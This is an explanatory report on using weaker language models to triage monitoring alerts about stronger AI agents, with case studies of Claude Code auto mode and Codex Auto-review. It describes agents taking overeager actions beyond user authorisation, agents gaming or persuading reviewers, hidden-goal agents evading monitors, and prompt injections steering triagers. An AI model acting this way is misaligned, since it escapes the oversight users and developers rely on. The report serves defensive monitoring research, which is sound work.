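# Using weaker language models to triage alerts about stronger AI agents

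## How one model triages alerts about another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by running commands, editing files, browsing the web or sending messages. It often runs for hours without anyone watching each step. The transcript of a run contains the user's messages, the agent's own text, its tool calls and their results. A monitor is any model or classifier that reads a transcript, or a single action from it, and judges whether the agent's conduct was harmful or unauthorised. An alert is a monitor's flag on an action or a run.

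Agents act too often for people to check everything, and asking people to approve each step works poorly. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts, and over time some stop paying close attention to them. Having the best available model check everything takes a lot of computing. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. It can also be slow, because checking each action before it runs delays the agent, as *Lightweight Restraints for Powerful Agents* (Ferrao and Kumar, 2026) points out. Nearly all of this effort goes into reading harmless work, since harmful actions are rare. Developers therefore use a triager, a model that decides which actions or alerts to drop and which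 to send to a reviewer that needs more time or computing.

Several things can lead an agent to act in a way that warrants an alert. It may take an overeager action, a step that serves the user's task but goes beyond what the user authorised. In an example Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches in a code repository, and the agent started deleting branches on the remote server. An agent may also follow a prompt injection, which is text meant to instruct the model, placed in material it reads, such as a web page or an email. It may misjudge how far the effects of a command reach, or it may pursue an aim of its own.

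Monitors differ in what they read. Some read only the agent's tool calls, while others also read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it runs, instead of text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines a monitor by the part of the transcript it sees, how often it checks, and how it scores suspicion. The operator then sets a threshold, and any score that reaches it becomes an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms.

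Recall is the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and one minus recall is its false-negative rate. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. Unlike the other measures, precision depends on how common harmful cases are in the traffic.

### Three arrangements

The phrase "a weak model watching a strong one" covers at least three designs, which miss real problems at different points in the process.

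In one design, a screen that uses little compute checks everything and passes some of it to a stronger reviewer. OpenAI's monitoring works this way, with classifiers running on the model's activations at every token and more compute-intensive automated investigators reviewing what the classifiers flag. The danger is that the screen may rate a harmful action as harmless, in which case it raises no alert and no one rechecks the action.

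In another arrangement, a noisy detector comes first and a second model clears its alerts. The detector might be a set of rules, or a model told to flag anything it is unsure about. Its recall is high but most of its alerts are false, so the second model mostly dismisses alerts. The risk is a suppressed true alert, which is a real problem that one stage flagged and a later stage or person dismissed. Unlike a silent miss, a suppressed true alert leaves an entry in a log.

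In the third design, one weak monitor reports straight to people, with no second model to correct its ratings. The design comes from AI control, the study of how to deploy an agent safely even if the agent tries to cause harm. In the protocol that Ferrao and Kumar describe, a weaker model that developers trust not to cause harm rates the agent's actions, and people audit the ones it rates most suspicious. The operator sets the threshold by deciding what share of harmless runs people have time to read, and judges the monitor by its recall at that false-positive rate.

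Both two-model designs are cascades, in which monitors run in sequence and each later one sees only what the earlier one passed on. A real system can fit both designs. Claude Code's auto mode runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then takes a slower look at only what the filter flags, so the filter is both a low-compute screen and a noisy detector.

"Weaker" is equally vague. It can mean a smaller model, an older one, or the same model allowed less reasoning. All three save computing, but they differ in how well they address the risk that the triager sides with the agent, as discussed below.

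### Before the action or after it

A monitor can review an action before it runs or read the record afterwards, and the same error rate has different consequences in each case.

When actions are reviewed before they run, a miss lets a harmful action go ahead and a false alarm causes an interruption. *ScopeJudge* (2026), a study of monitors for agents that do security testing, treats these errors as unequally harmful. In that setting, a miss means the agent violates the limits on the test, while a false alarm sends a legitimate action to a person. Enough false alarms risk causing the approval fatigue that monitors were supposed to relieve.

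Reviewing a run after it ends delays nothing and lets the monitor read the whole run, but funds may have left the account by then. Pramod and colleagues credit a monitor only if its first flag falls between the agent's first commitment to anything harmful and the tool call that completes the harmful goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 71 is correct but too late to prevent the theft. The median window between commitment and completion was 10 messages when a user had split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and 2 when the attack was a prompt injection. A monitor that checked every ten messages would therefore usually flag the injections too late.

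A monitor can also stop an agent partway through a task, but this disrupts legitimate work whenever the monitor is wrong. *Interactive Monitoring* (Shan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a milder approach, in which the monitor could question agents during the run but not block their actions. The agents had a hidden second objective, which they completed in 20.7% of runs, against 46.0% when they only expected to be watched. Each question came after the action that prompted it, so questioning reduced later harm but could not undo the first step.

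### The arithmetic of a cascade

When both stages must flag a case, the recall of the cascade is

P(stage 1 flags | harmful) × P(stage 2 flags | harmful and flagged by stage 1),

where the bar means "given that". The right-hand factor is at most 1. The cascade can therefore never have higher recall than stage 1 alone, however good the second model is, because the second model never sees what the first one dropped. The false-positive rate follows the same pattern with "harmless" in place of "harmful". Adding a stage gives up some recall in return for fewer false alarms.

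Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. Stage 1 flags 95% of the harmful actions and 8% of the harmless ones. Stage 2 keeps 90% of the real alerts it receives and 5% of the false ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Stage 1 flags | 95 | 79,992 | 0.12% |
| Stage 2 keeps | 85.5 | 4,000 | 2.1% |
| Stage 2 dismisses | 9.5 | 75,992 | 0.0125% |
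| Stage 1 never flags | 5 | 919,908 | 0.0005% |

Only about one in 840 Stage 1 alerts is real, even though the stage's performance looks respectable. At five minutes an alert, people would need about 6,700 hours to read them all. The reason to use triage is that Stage 2 cuts this to about 340 hours and raises the share of real alerts to one in 48.

As the fourth row shows, stage 2 dismisses about 76,000 alerts, including 9 or 10 real ones, nearly twice as many as stage 1 missed. These are hard to find by rechecking, because a dismissed alert has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being real, only slightly higher than the 1 in 10,000 chance for an action picked at random. Rechecking 1,000 randomly chosen dismissed alerts would give roughly a 12% chance of finding at least one real problem.

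Low precision of this kind is an old difficulty in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector, because intrusions are so rare among ordinary events. If p is the share of cases that are harmful, then

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false-positive rate).

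With a small p, the harmless cases swamp the rest unless the false-positive rate is tiny as well.

Published tests of monitors mostly don't show how far precision falls when attacks are rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations, in which attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. It also calculated how its own detectors would perform at lower attack rates. One had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time. If 2% of runs were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each real one. If 0.1% were attacked, its precision would be 0.4%. The paper also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model, in this case Claude Sonnet 5.5, to judge whether each action serves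 the user's goal. At a 2% attack rate, its implied precision was 32% on one benchmark and 5% on another, so a precision figure is of little use without a description of the traffic it was measured on.

Low base rates also affect the people who review alerts at the end of the process. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. If 1% of assignments involved sabotage and the auditors behaved the same way, 1.6% of their flags would be correct. This figure is only an illustration, since auditors might well behave differently if they expected sabotage to be rare, but human reviewers can't be relied on to correct all of the models' mistakes.

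### Why separate scores do not multiply

The two stages' rates could be multiplied in the table above because stage 2's 90% and 5% were rates among the alerts that stage 1 had passed on. If a developer instead tests each monitor separately on ordinary traffic, multiplying their rates may give the wrong result.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. The algebra holds for any two yes-or-no events, so it works for flags too. If two monitors separately flag harmful cases at rates r₁ and r₂, and ρ is the correlation between their flags on those cases, then both flag a share of

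r₁r₂ + ρ√(r₁(1 − r₁) r₂(1 − r₂)).

The product of the two monitors' recalls, r₁r₂, equals the share of harmful actions that both flag only when the correlation between their flags, ρ, is zero. With recalls of 95% and 90%, the product is 85.5%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises the actual share to 87.5%, so the error is small. The error is much larger for false positives. If the monitors have false-positive rates of 8% and 5%, each measured on ordinary traffic, the product is 0.4%, but with the same correlation among harmless actions, both monitors flag 2.2%. In a million harmless actions, that is about 21,700 false alerts, when a developer relying on the product would have planned for 4,000.

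Stage 2 receives only the runs that stage 1 flagged, and it may flag harmless ones for the same reasons. Abbasi and colleagues found that the detector with 7.6% precision flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs and 39% of harmless runs built to be hard to tell from attacks. The hard runs therefore make up a much larger share of what reaches stage 2 than of a random sample of traffic.

Recall can also drop below the product if the two monitors tend to miss different cases. Two monitors that each catch 60% of harmful cases might both flag anywhere from 20% to 60% of them, while the product is 36%. Even when their misses don't follow this pattern, requiring agreement can miss cases that one monitor would have caught alone. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a rule that halted an agent only if a probe and a text-based detector both flagged the same tool call. At strict thresholds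 the text-based detector missed most leaks of information, so the rule missed leaks that the probe would have caught. Flags also clustered in the same runs instead of occurring independently from one call to the next. At a 5% flag rate per call, independence predicted at least one flag in 69% of runs, but the actual figure was 59%.

Different models' errors tend to be correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the wrong answers. The overlap was greater between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even those from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found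 that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

Using a second monitor from another developer helps little. Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of open models judge factual claims. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose slightly. Each model's error rate mattered about as much as the overlap between their errors. All of these studies use exam questions or short factual claims, and two monitors reading the transcript of a long agent run might agree more or less often than the models in these studies did.

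Shared blind spots do the most harm when an operator runs two monitors side by side and relies on each to catch what the other misses. Gorbett and colleagues describe two reviewers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both fail on 0.5% of cases. If the errors overlap completely, both fail on 5%. An operator shouldn't rely on stage 2 of a cascade to catch what stage 1 misses, because stage 2 never reads the cases stage 1 dismisses.

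### Why choose a weaker triager

One reason to put a weaker model at the front of a cascade is cost. The first model reads every case, so its price per case accounts for most of the total cost. A stronger model behind it is affordable because it reads so few cases. Ferrao and Kumar, who built low-cost monitors, recommend them as a first line of defence in front of stronger ones and advise against relying on them alone.

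The other reason to use a weaker model is trust. If developers suspect that an agent may have hidden aims, a copy of that agent is a risky choice of judge, since it might share those aims and let the agent's actions through. A less capable model is less likely to be able to hide such aims and act on them. Weak-to-strong monitoring, in which a less capable model judges the conduct of a more capable one, rests on this reasoning. *Back to Basics* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that the monitor is trustworthy and that the agent may have a secret goal. Weakness alone does not establish that a monitor is trustworthy. The argument from trust also fails when the triager is the agent's own model with less room to reason, although that triager still costs less to run.

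The usual objection to having a weaker model triage these alerts is that it may not understand what it sees. Ben-Levi and colleagues ran six inexpensive monitors on attacks by a much stronger agent and sorted 1,200 of the monitors' failures by type. A little over half fit the objection: in 621 the monitor did not detect the harmful action at all. In 34 it found only part of the attack. In most of the others the monitor noticed the problem but misjudged it. It described the harmful behaviour but accepted an innocent explanation in 273 cases, and identified the attack but gave it too low a score in 272. Other researchers had refined these attacks to look unsuspicious, so the proportions may not carry over to clumsier misconduct.

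## Approving a coding agent's actions: Claude Code auto mode and Codex Auto-review

Two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, now come with a triager. Both agents edit files and run commands on a programmer's machine, and both used to ask the user before taking risky steps. In spring 2026, their makers let a second model approve or reject these steps instead. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) dates the launch of Claude Code's auto mode to 24 March, and Codex's Auto-review followed about a month later. Both systems review an action before it runs, and the user may never learn that the action needed approval.

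### How auto mode sorts actions

Most actions never reach the reviewing model. Anthropic lets tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, run without review, along with any command that matches a rule the user has written. Claude Code sets aside very broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, when auto mode starts, because they would let the agent run almost anything unreviewed. The agent can also create and edit files inside the project directory without review. Anthropic exempts these edits because it thinks routine coding shouldn't have to wait for a check and people can inspect the edits later through version control.

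Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests, file operations outside the project and the launch of subagents (agents that take on part of the work). The classifier is a language model with a long, mostly fixed prompt, and it reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. In the first stage, it outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". The action runs if the answer is no. If the answer is yes, the same model reads the same prompt again, but with a final instruction to reason before deciding. Only this second stage can block an action. Because the two prompts differ only at the end, the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation.

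Both stages ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. The first stage was weaker only because it could not reason before deciding. When it flagged an action, the same model reviewed that action again, this time with reasoning.

The prompt contains more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, sending internal data outside, switching off logging, and pushing changes straight to a shared main branch. The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then checks whether the user authorised it. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. The classifier must also judge what a command would do, whatever its wording. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to assess the script.

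After a block, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way and not to work around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in all, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. At launch, a run with no user present ended at that point, and Anthropic described the limit as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, such runs now continue. The blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent can try others.

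Subagents need a separate check because they get their instructions from the main agent, and the classifier would otherwise treat those instructions as the user's. The classifier reviews the task when the main agent hands it over, and can block it. It also reviews the subagent's work at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the result.

### Which model does the reviewing now

Auto mode began as a research preview on a single subscription plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. It became the default for new sessions on most subscriptions in August 2026, and it is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The classifier now uses Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and users have been able to choose another model since version 2.1.302. Anthropic is moving the review to its own servers, where it runs as part of the agent's ordinary model requests. Anthropic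 doesn't name the server-side model in its documentation.

The agent under review is often newer or larger than the classifier. Auto mode works with Anthropic's most capable public models, the Fable line, and a test in November 2026 paired a Sonnet 5.5 agent with the Sonnet 5 classifier. If the classifier or the server returns no usable verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. This prevents unreviewed actions from running during an outage, but it can make a broken reviewer look strict, as the November test showed.

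### What the second stage dismisses

Anthropic's published error rates for the two stages date from the launch, when both ran on Sonnet 4.6. The company measured them on three sets of tool calls: 10,000 real calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or a later check had flagged, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless calls flagged (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
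|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Share of first-stage flags that the second stage dismissed | 95% | 11% | 4% |

The bottom row is calculated from the two above it. The first stage flagged 93.4% of the overeager actions and the whole pipeline blocked 83%, so the second stage dismissed about 11% of the overeager actions that the first had flagged. The same calculation gives 4% for the leaks. Among 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would flag 850 and the second would clear 810 of them.

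The first stage had therefore flagged most of the real problems that got through, but the second stage wrongly dismissed them. These suppressed true alerts account for about six in ten of the missed overeager actions and about two thirds of the missed leaks.

Auto mode would hardly be usable without the second stage. If false blocks came at an even rate of 8.5%, a session would reach its limit of twenty blocks after about 235 reviewed calls. At the 0.4% rate with the second stage, it would take about 5,000 calls. Even then, most blocks may be mistaken. If one call in 1,000 were overeager, only about one block in six would be correct. This matters less than it would if people had to read every alert, because the agent usually just has to make one more attempt after a false block.

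The 17% is a rough figure because it corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The second stage's 11% is even less certain, since it is based on five or six cases. (The first stage's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.) The cases include only actions that somebody or something noticed. Overeager actions that went unnoticed might also be harder for the classifier to catch, and the table doesn't cover them.

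### Danger recognised, consent misjudged

Anthropic found that in most of the misses, the classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a forced push that overwrites a repository's history, but was wrong about whether the user had approved the action. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the classifier treated this as permission for a forced push that the user never mentioned. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier applied that approval to the new action. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the prompt but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

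The inexpensive monitors that Ben-Levi and colleagues tested sometimes failed in a similar way, by accepting an innocent explanation for harm they had detected. The agent in their tests was carrying out disguised attacks, whereas the agents in Anthropic's cases were trying to help, and the classifier based its excuse on what the user had really said. More knowledge of dangerous commands won't necessarily help a reviewer here, because it has to judge how much a user's vague sentence authorizes.

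Anthropic's current rules for auto mode define what counts as consent. Some actions stay blocked whatever the user says, and the built-in example is sending sensitive data externally. Other dangerous actions can go ahead if an exception covers them or if the user has described the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a forced push, but "clean up the repo" is too general. An approval normally covers one action and has to name what makes it dangerous, such as the branch. Users can also forbid actions in conversation, but the classifier rereads those instructions from the transcript each time, so a prohibition is lost if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. A user who needs certainty has to write a fixed rule, which applies before the classifier runs.

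In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control over the account. The classifier correctly blocked the action because the role gave more access than the user had requested.

### Auto mode compared with people

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what auto mode replaces. Anthropic called it a large improvement over running with no checks, but arguably a step back from careful manual approval. It later looked at how carefully people review actions in practice when approving them manually.

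Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had answered fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

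Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved. People refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the ones it blocked. Adding these testers as a second check after auto mode would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Some features of the study favour the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Since the dangerous command replaced an ordinary prompt, the user had presumably said nothing that could pass for consent, and misjudging consent was auto mode's main weakness in the earlier cases. The study also compares only how many dangerous commands each side caught, not how many harmless ones each would have refused. Even so, the testers' catch rate of 13.6% is very low, and it fits how people use Claude Code. Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans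 the agent presents before starting work, so they do push back on large questions that come up rarely.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that allow such use of their data, and Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged them. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a production database or worse, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was lower in auto mode at every severity level.

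This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users picked their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Both percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless auto mode sessions more readily than harmless manual ones, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode prevented no harm.

Customers report that auto mode suits them. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, which Vorwerck presents as a sign that the classifier is useful. However, false alarms alone could produce that number. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 reviewed calls has a 10% chance of at least one false block. One Gusto engineer still switches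 out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when working on production infrastructure, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes.

### The Apollo Research pilot

Anthropic created the synthetic data leaks used in the launch tests, many of them disguised. For an outside test, it had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spend two weeks attacking the classifier by inserting synthetic harmful actions into real coding transcripts. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks, and Anthropic changed the classifier in response. Apollo then retested it, including on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

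On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed and missed about 2% of those the old one caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen set, the new one would miss roughly 8%, so most of the improvement would have carried over to attacks the company hadn't prepared for. Apollo designed these attacks to find weak points, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

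The improvement came mainly from giving the classifier more information about the environment. For example, it can now consider whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard work that the user hasn't saved to version control. Claude Code runs the second check itself and passes the result to the classifier.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex runs its coding agent in a sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit a specified part of the disk and run local commands, but by default can't use the network. Actions within those limits run without review. When the agent needs to exceed them, it asks for permission, and a separate Codex agent with a narrower task decides. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects. It reads tool outputs as well as tool calls, and can look things up itself, though it rarely does.

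*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex use inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user under manual approval. Instead, they went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

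The reviewer agreed with 99.1% of the approvals given by OpenAI's own users. This is a good measure of how rarely it gets in the way, but a flawed measure of accuracy, because it treats users' approvals as correct and people approve nearly everything. OpenAI tested safety on partly synthetic cases, since its own traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the synthetic overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. On a harder monitoring benchmark, its catch rate was 96.1%, with a run counted as caught if the reviewer denied at least one action in it.

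OpenAI's 90.3% isn't directly comparable with auto mode's 83%, because Anthropic tested on a small number of real cases and OpenAI used synthetic ones. OpenAI's figure also leaves out harmful actions that never reach the reviewer. If a third of all harmful actions happened inside the sandbox, the system would stop about 60% of the total. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions may act within the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions, or may make a request that looks harmless. They advise against treating Auto-review as protection against such an agent and recommend other monitoring alongside it, including monitoring of the chain of thought.

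A sandbox has an advantage over auto mode's list of exempt actions because it enforces limits on what an unreviewed action can do. Commands inside the sandbox can't send data over the network while network access is off, but they can still damage files the agent has permission to edit.

At launch, the reviewer was GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to low reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, more powerful models were better at detecting risk and at working out what the user intended, so using more computing would probably have improved the reviewer's accuracy. *Purpose-Built Agent Models* describes a code change in April 2026 that replaced the fixed name GPT-5.4 with a dedicated identifier, "codex-auto-review", and Anthropic mentions a new version of Auto-review from around the end of July. By November, Codex version 0.164.0 was using GPT-5.6 Luna, which is less capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

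Denials work much as they do in auto mode. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex tells the agent not to reach the same result by another route, and it ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can approve a denied action for a single retry. The retry goes to the reviewer along with the user's approval, and the reviewer can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

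### When the request is vague

Independent researchers have tested both systems on requests that don't state their limits, and the results are much worse than the companies' own. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine tasks such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old branches. Each request made its aim clear but could leave open which items the agent was allowed to act on, and an answer key listed the permitted items. The April version of auto mode approved 81% of the actions that went beyond those items.

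Part of that came from the exemption for file edits. More than a third of the actions that changed anything were edits inside the project, which the classifier never saw. The benchmark kept its records of jobs and stored items in project files, and when the agent couldn't find the usual command, it edited those files directly. Version control is a poor safeguard against such edits when the file controls something that is running. But the classifier also allowed 70.3% of the out-of-bounds actions it did review, and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues say these rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their requests to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

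In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests on the November versions. Claude Code's classifier, now Sonnet 5, approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), and Codex's reviewer approved 78 of 84 (93%). Neither was significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than a permitted one. The samples are small and the verdicts are unstable. When the researchers resubmitted the 24 Claude Code actions, the classifier approved 10 in one run and 16 in another.

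It is debatable how far the reviewers are at fault. Across the three products in the study, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. For example, one request was to delete old files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention ownership, so no reviewer could have known that rule. But under auto mode's prompt, anything the agent picks for itself counts as unauthorised, and Anthropic lists an agent guessing which job to cancel as an example of what the classifier should block. By that standard, many of the approvals were still mistakes.

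The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which items were in scope, and resubmitted the recorded actions. Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8%, and Codex's from 92% to between 20% and 26%. False blocks also fell, to 2% and 3%. When the agents repeated the whole task with the added sentence, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete, which real instructions seldom are.

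A stronger reviewer didn't make up for the missing information. When Yang and colleagues replaced Codex's reviewer with GPT-5.6 Sol, misses rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. With Claude Opus 5.5 as Claude Code's classifier, misses dropped from 10 to 1 out of 24, but according to the logs, the model had refused to answer every second-stage request, and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. These results qualify OpenAI's finding about stronger reviewers but don't contradict it, since more capability helps a reviewer weigh the information it has but can't supply a limit that the user never stated.

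Codex's remaining misses have a different cause from the one Anthropic found in auto mode, whose classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Codex's reviewer rates an action's risk and its authorisation separately. With the scope stated, it gave 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions a low authorisation rating. Of those 76, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually on the grounds that the action was small or reversible.

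### Harm that the command doesn't show

Some commands reveal almost nothing about their effects. A command to clean and rebuild a project may delete temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on a script in the project. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a project's own tool deleted or overwrote a file it should have left alone, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command. They ran auto mode's rules and two stages with substitute models, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the classifier, so the results tell us more about the design than about Anthropic's product. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks.

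They then replaced the classifier with a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives the reviewer a short report of the changes, and undoes them all if the reviewer rejects them. With the same agent and the same reviewing model, harm fell to 6.9%. The method added little delay, but it can't undo effects outside the copy, so the copy must have no network access. Codex wouldn't have reviewed most of these actions, because they stay inside its sandbox.

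Outside Claude Code, Wu and colleagues also tried a weaker reviewing model. It blocked 53.9% of the harmless twins without the report and only 4.9% with it. However, it let harm through in 25.5% of tasks without the report and 33.3% with it, while the stronger reviewer, given the same reports, did so in 7.8%. Evidence about a command's effects prevented most of the weaker model's false alarms but did not help it recognise harm.

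## Whether text in the transcript can steer the triager

A triager needs evidence about what an action will do, but much of that evidence is text that neither the user nor the developer wrote. Some of it comes from web pages, emails and downloaded files that the agent reads. Any of these may contain a prompt injection, and a triager that reads tool results reads the injection too. The agent writes the rest, and the triager may believe its messages, reasoning and code comments, which often explain why an action is fine.

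An agent's text can steer the triager even when the agent isn't being deceptive. Anthropic gives the examples that an agent might write that the user implicitly approved the action earlier, or that the agent definitely owns what it is about to change. An overeager agent could write either one sincerely. Trębacz and colleagues point out that Codex's main agent is optimised to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a required approval as one more obstacle. OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer, and its limit on repeated denials is partly meant to make such attempts less likely.

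Misleading text does more damage in a cascade than with a single reviewer, because a case is cleared if the text misleads any one stage, and later stages never review it.

Ordinary error rates don't measure this risk. A recall of 90% is usually an average over cases that nobody wrote to mislead the monitor. Someone who finds wording that misleads the monitor can reuse it, and the monitor might then miss almost every case that contains it.

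### What auto mode's classifier doesn't read

Text can't steer a classifier that never receives it, so Anthropic designed Claude Code's auto mode to remove the agent's messages, its descriptions of its tool calls and all tool output before the classifier reads the transcript. The classifier receives mainly the user's messages and the commands themselves.

Anthropic argues that the classifier rarely needs the parts of the transcript it isn't shown. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent tries to follow it. The classifier isn't given the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this, which is reason enough to block the action.

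The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. If the agent cancels a computing job using a job number the user never mentioned, the agent may have looked the number up or made it up. In a similar example from Anthropic's current documentation, the agent runs a command that shows a code repository is public, but the classifier doesn't receive the output and may continue to treat the repository as private.

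Claude Code gives the classifier some of the missing facts separately. Anthropic says that auto mode checks whether the destination of a code push is public, private or trusted, and that it shows the classifier the repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work. Each check covers a narrow question that Anthropic chose in advance, so the results leave much less room for persuasion than a page of tool output does.

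The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and the tool results. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's framing less chance to influence the decision. When the classifier read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because it could not see their requests.

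Tool results wouldn't have helped much with the vague requests Yang and colleagues studied, because the results rarely stated the limits the agents broke.

Some text that the user didn't type still reaches the classifier. It reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project, so that a rule such as "never force push" applies to both the agent and the classifier. It may also see comments in scripts that the agent writes. The classifier ignores auto mode rules in the project's own settings files, because a downloaded repository could otherwise bring its own exceptions.

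Codex's reviewer reads more. According to OpenAI, it gets a compact transcript with the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and the relevant tool calls and results. This may let the reviewer see where a job number came from, but it also exposes the reviewer to hostile text and to the agent's own account of what it did.

### Scanning what the agent reads

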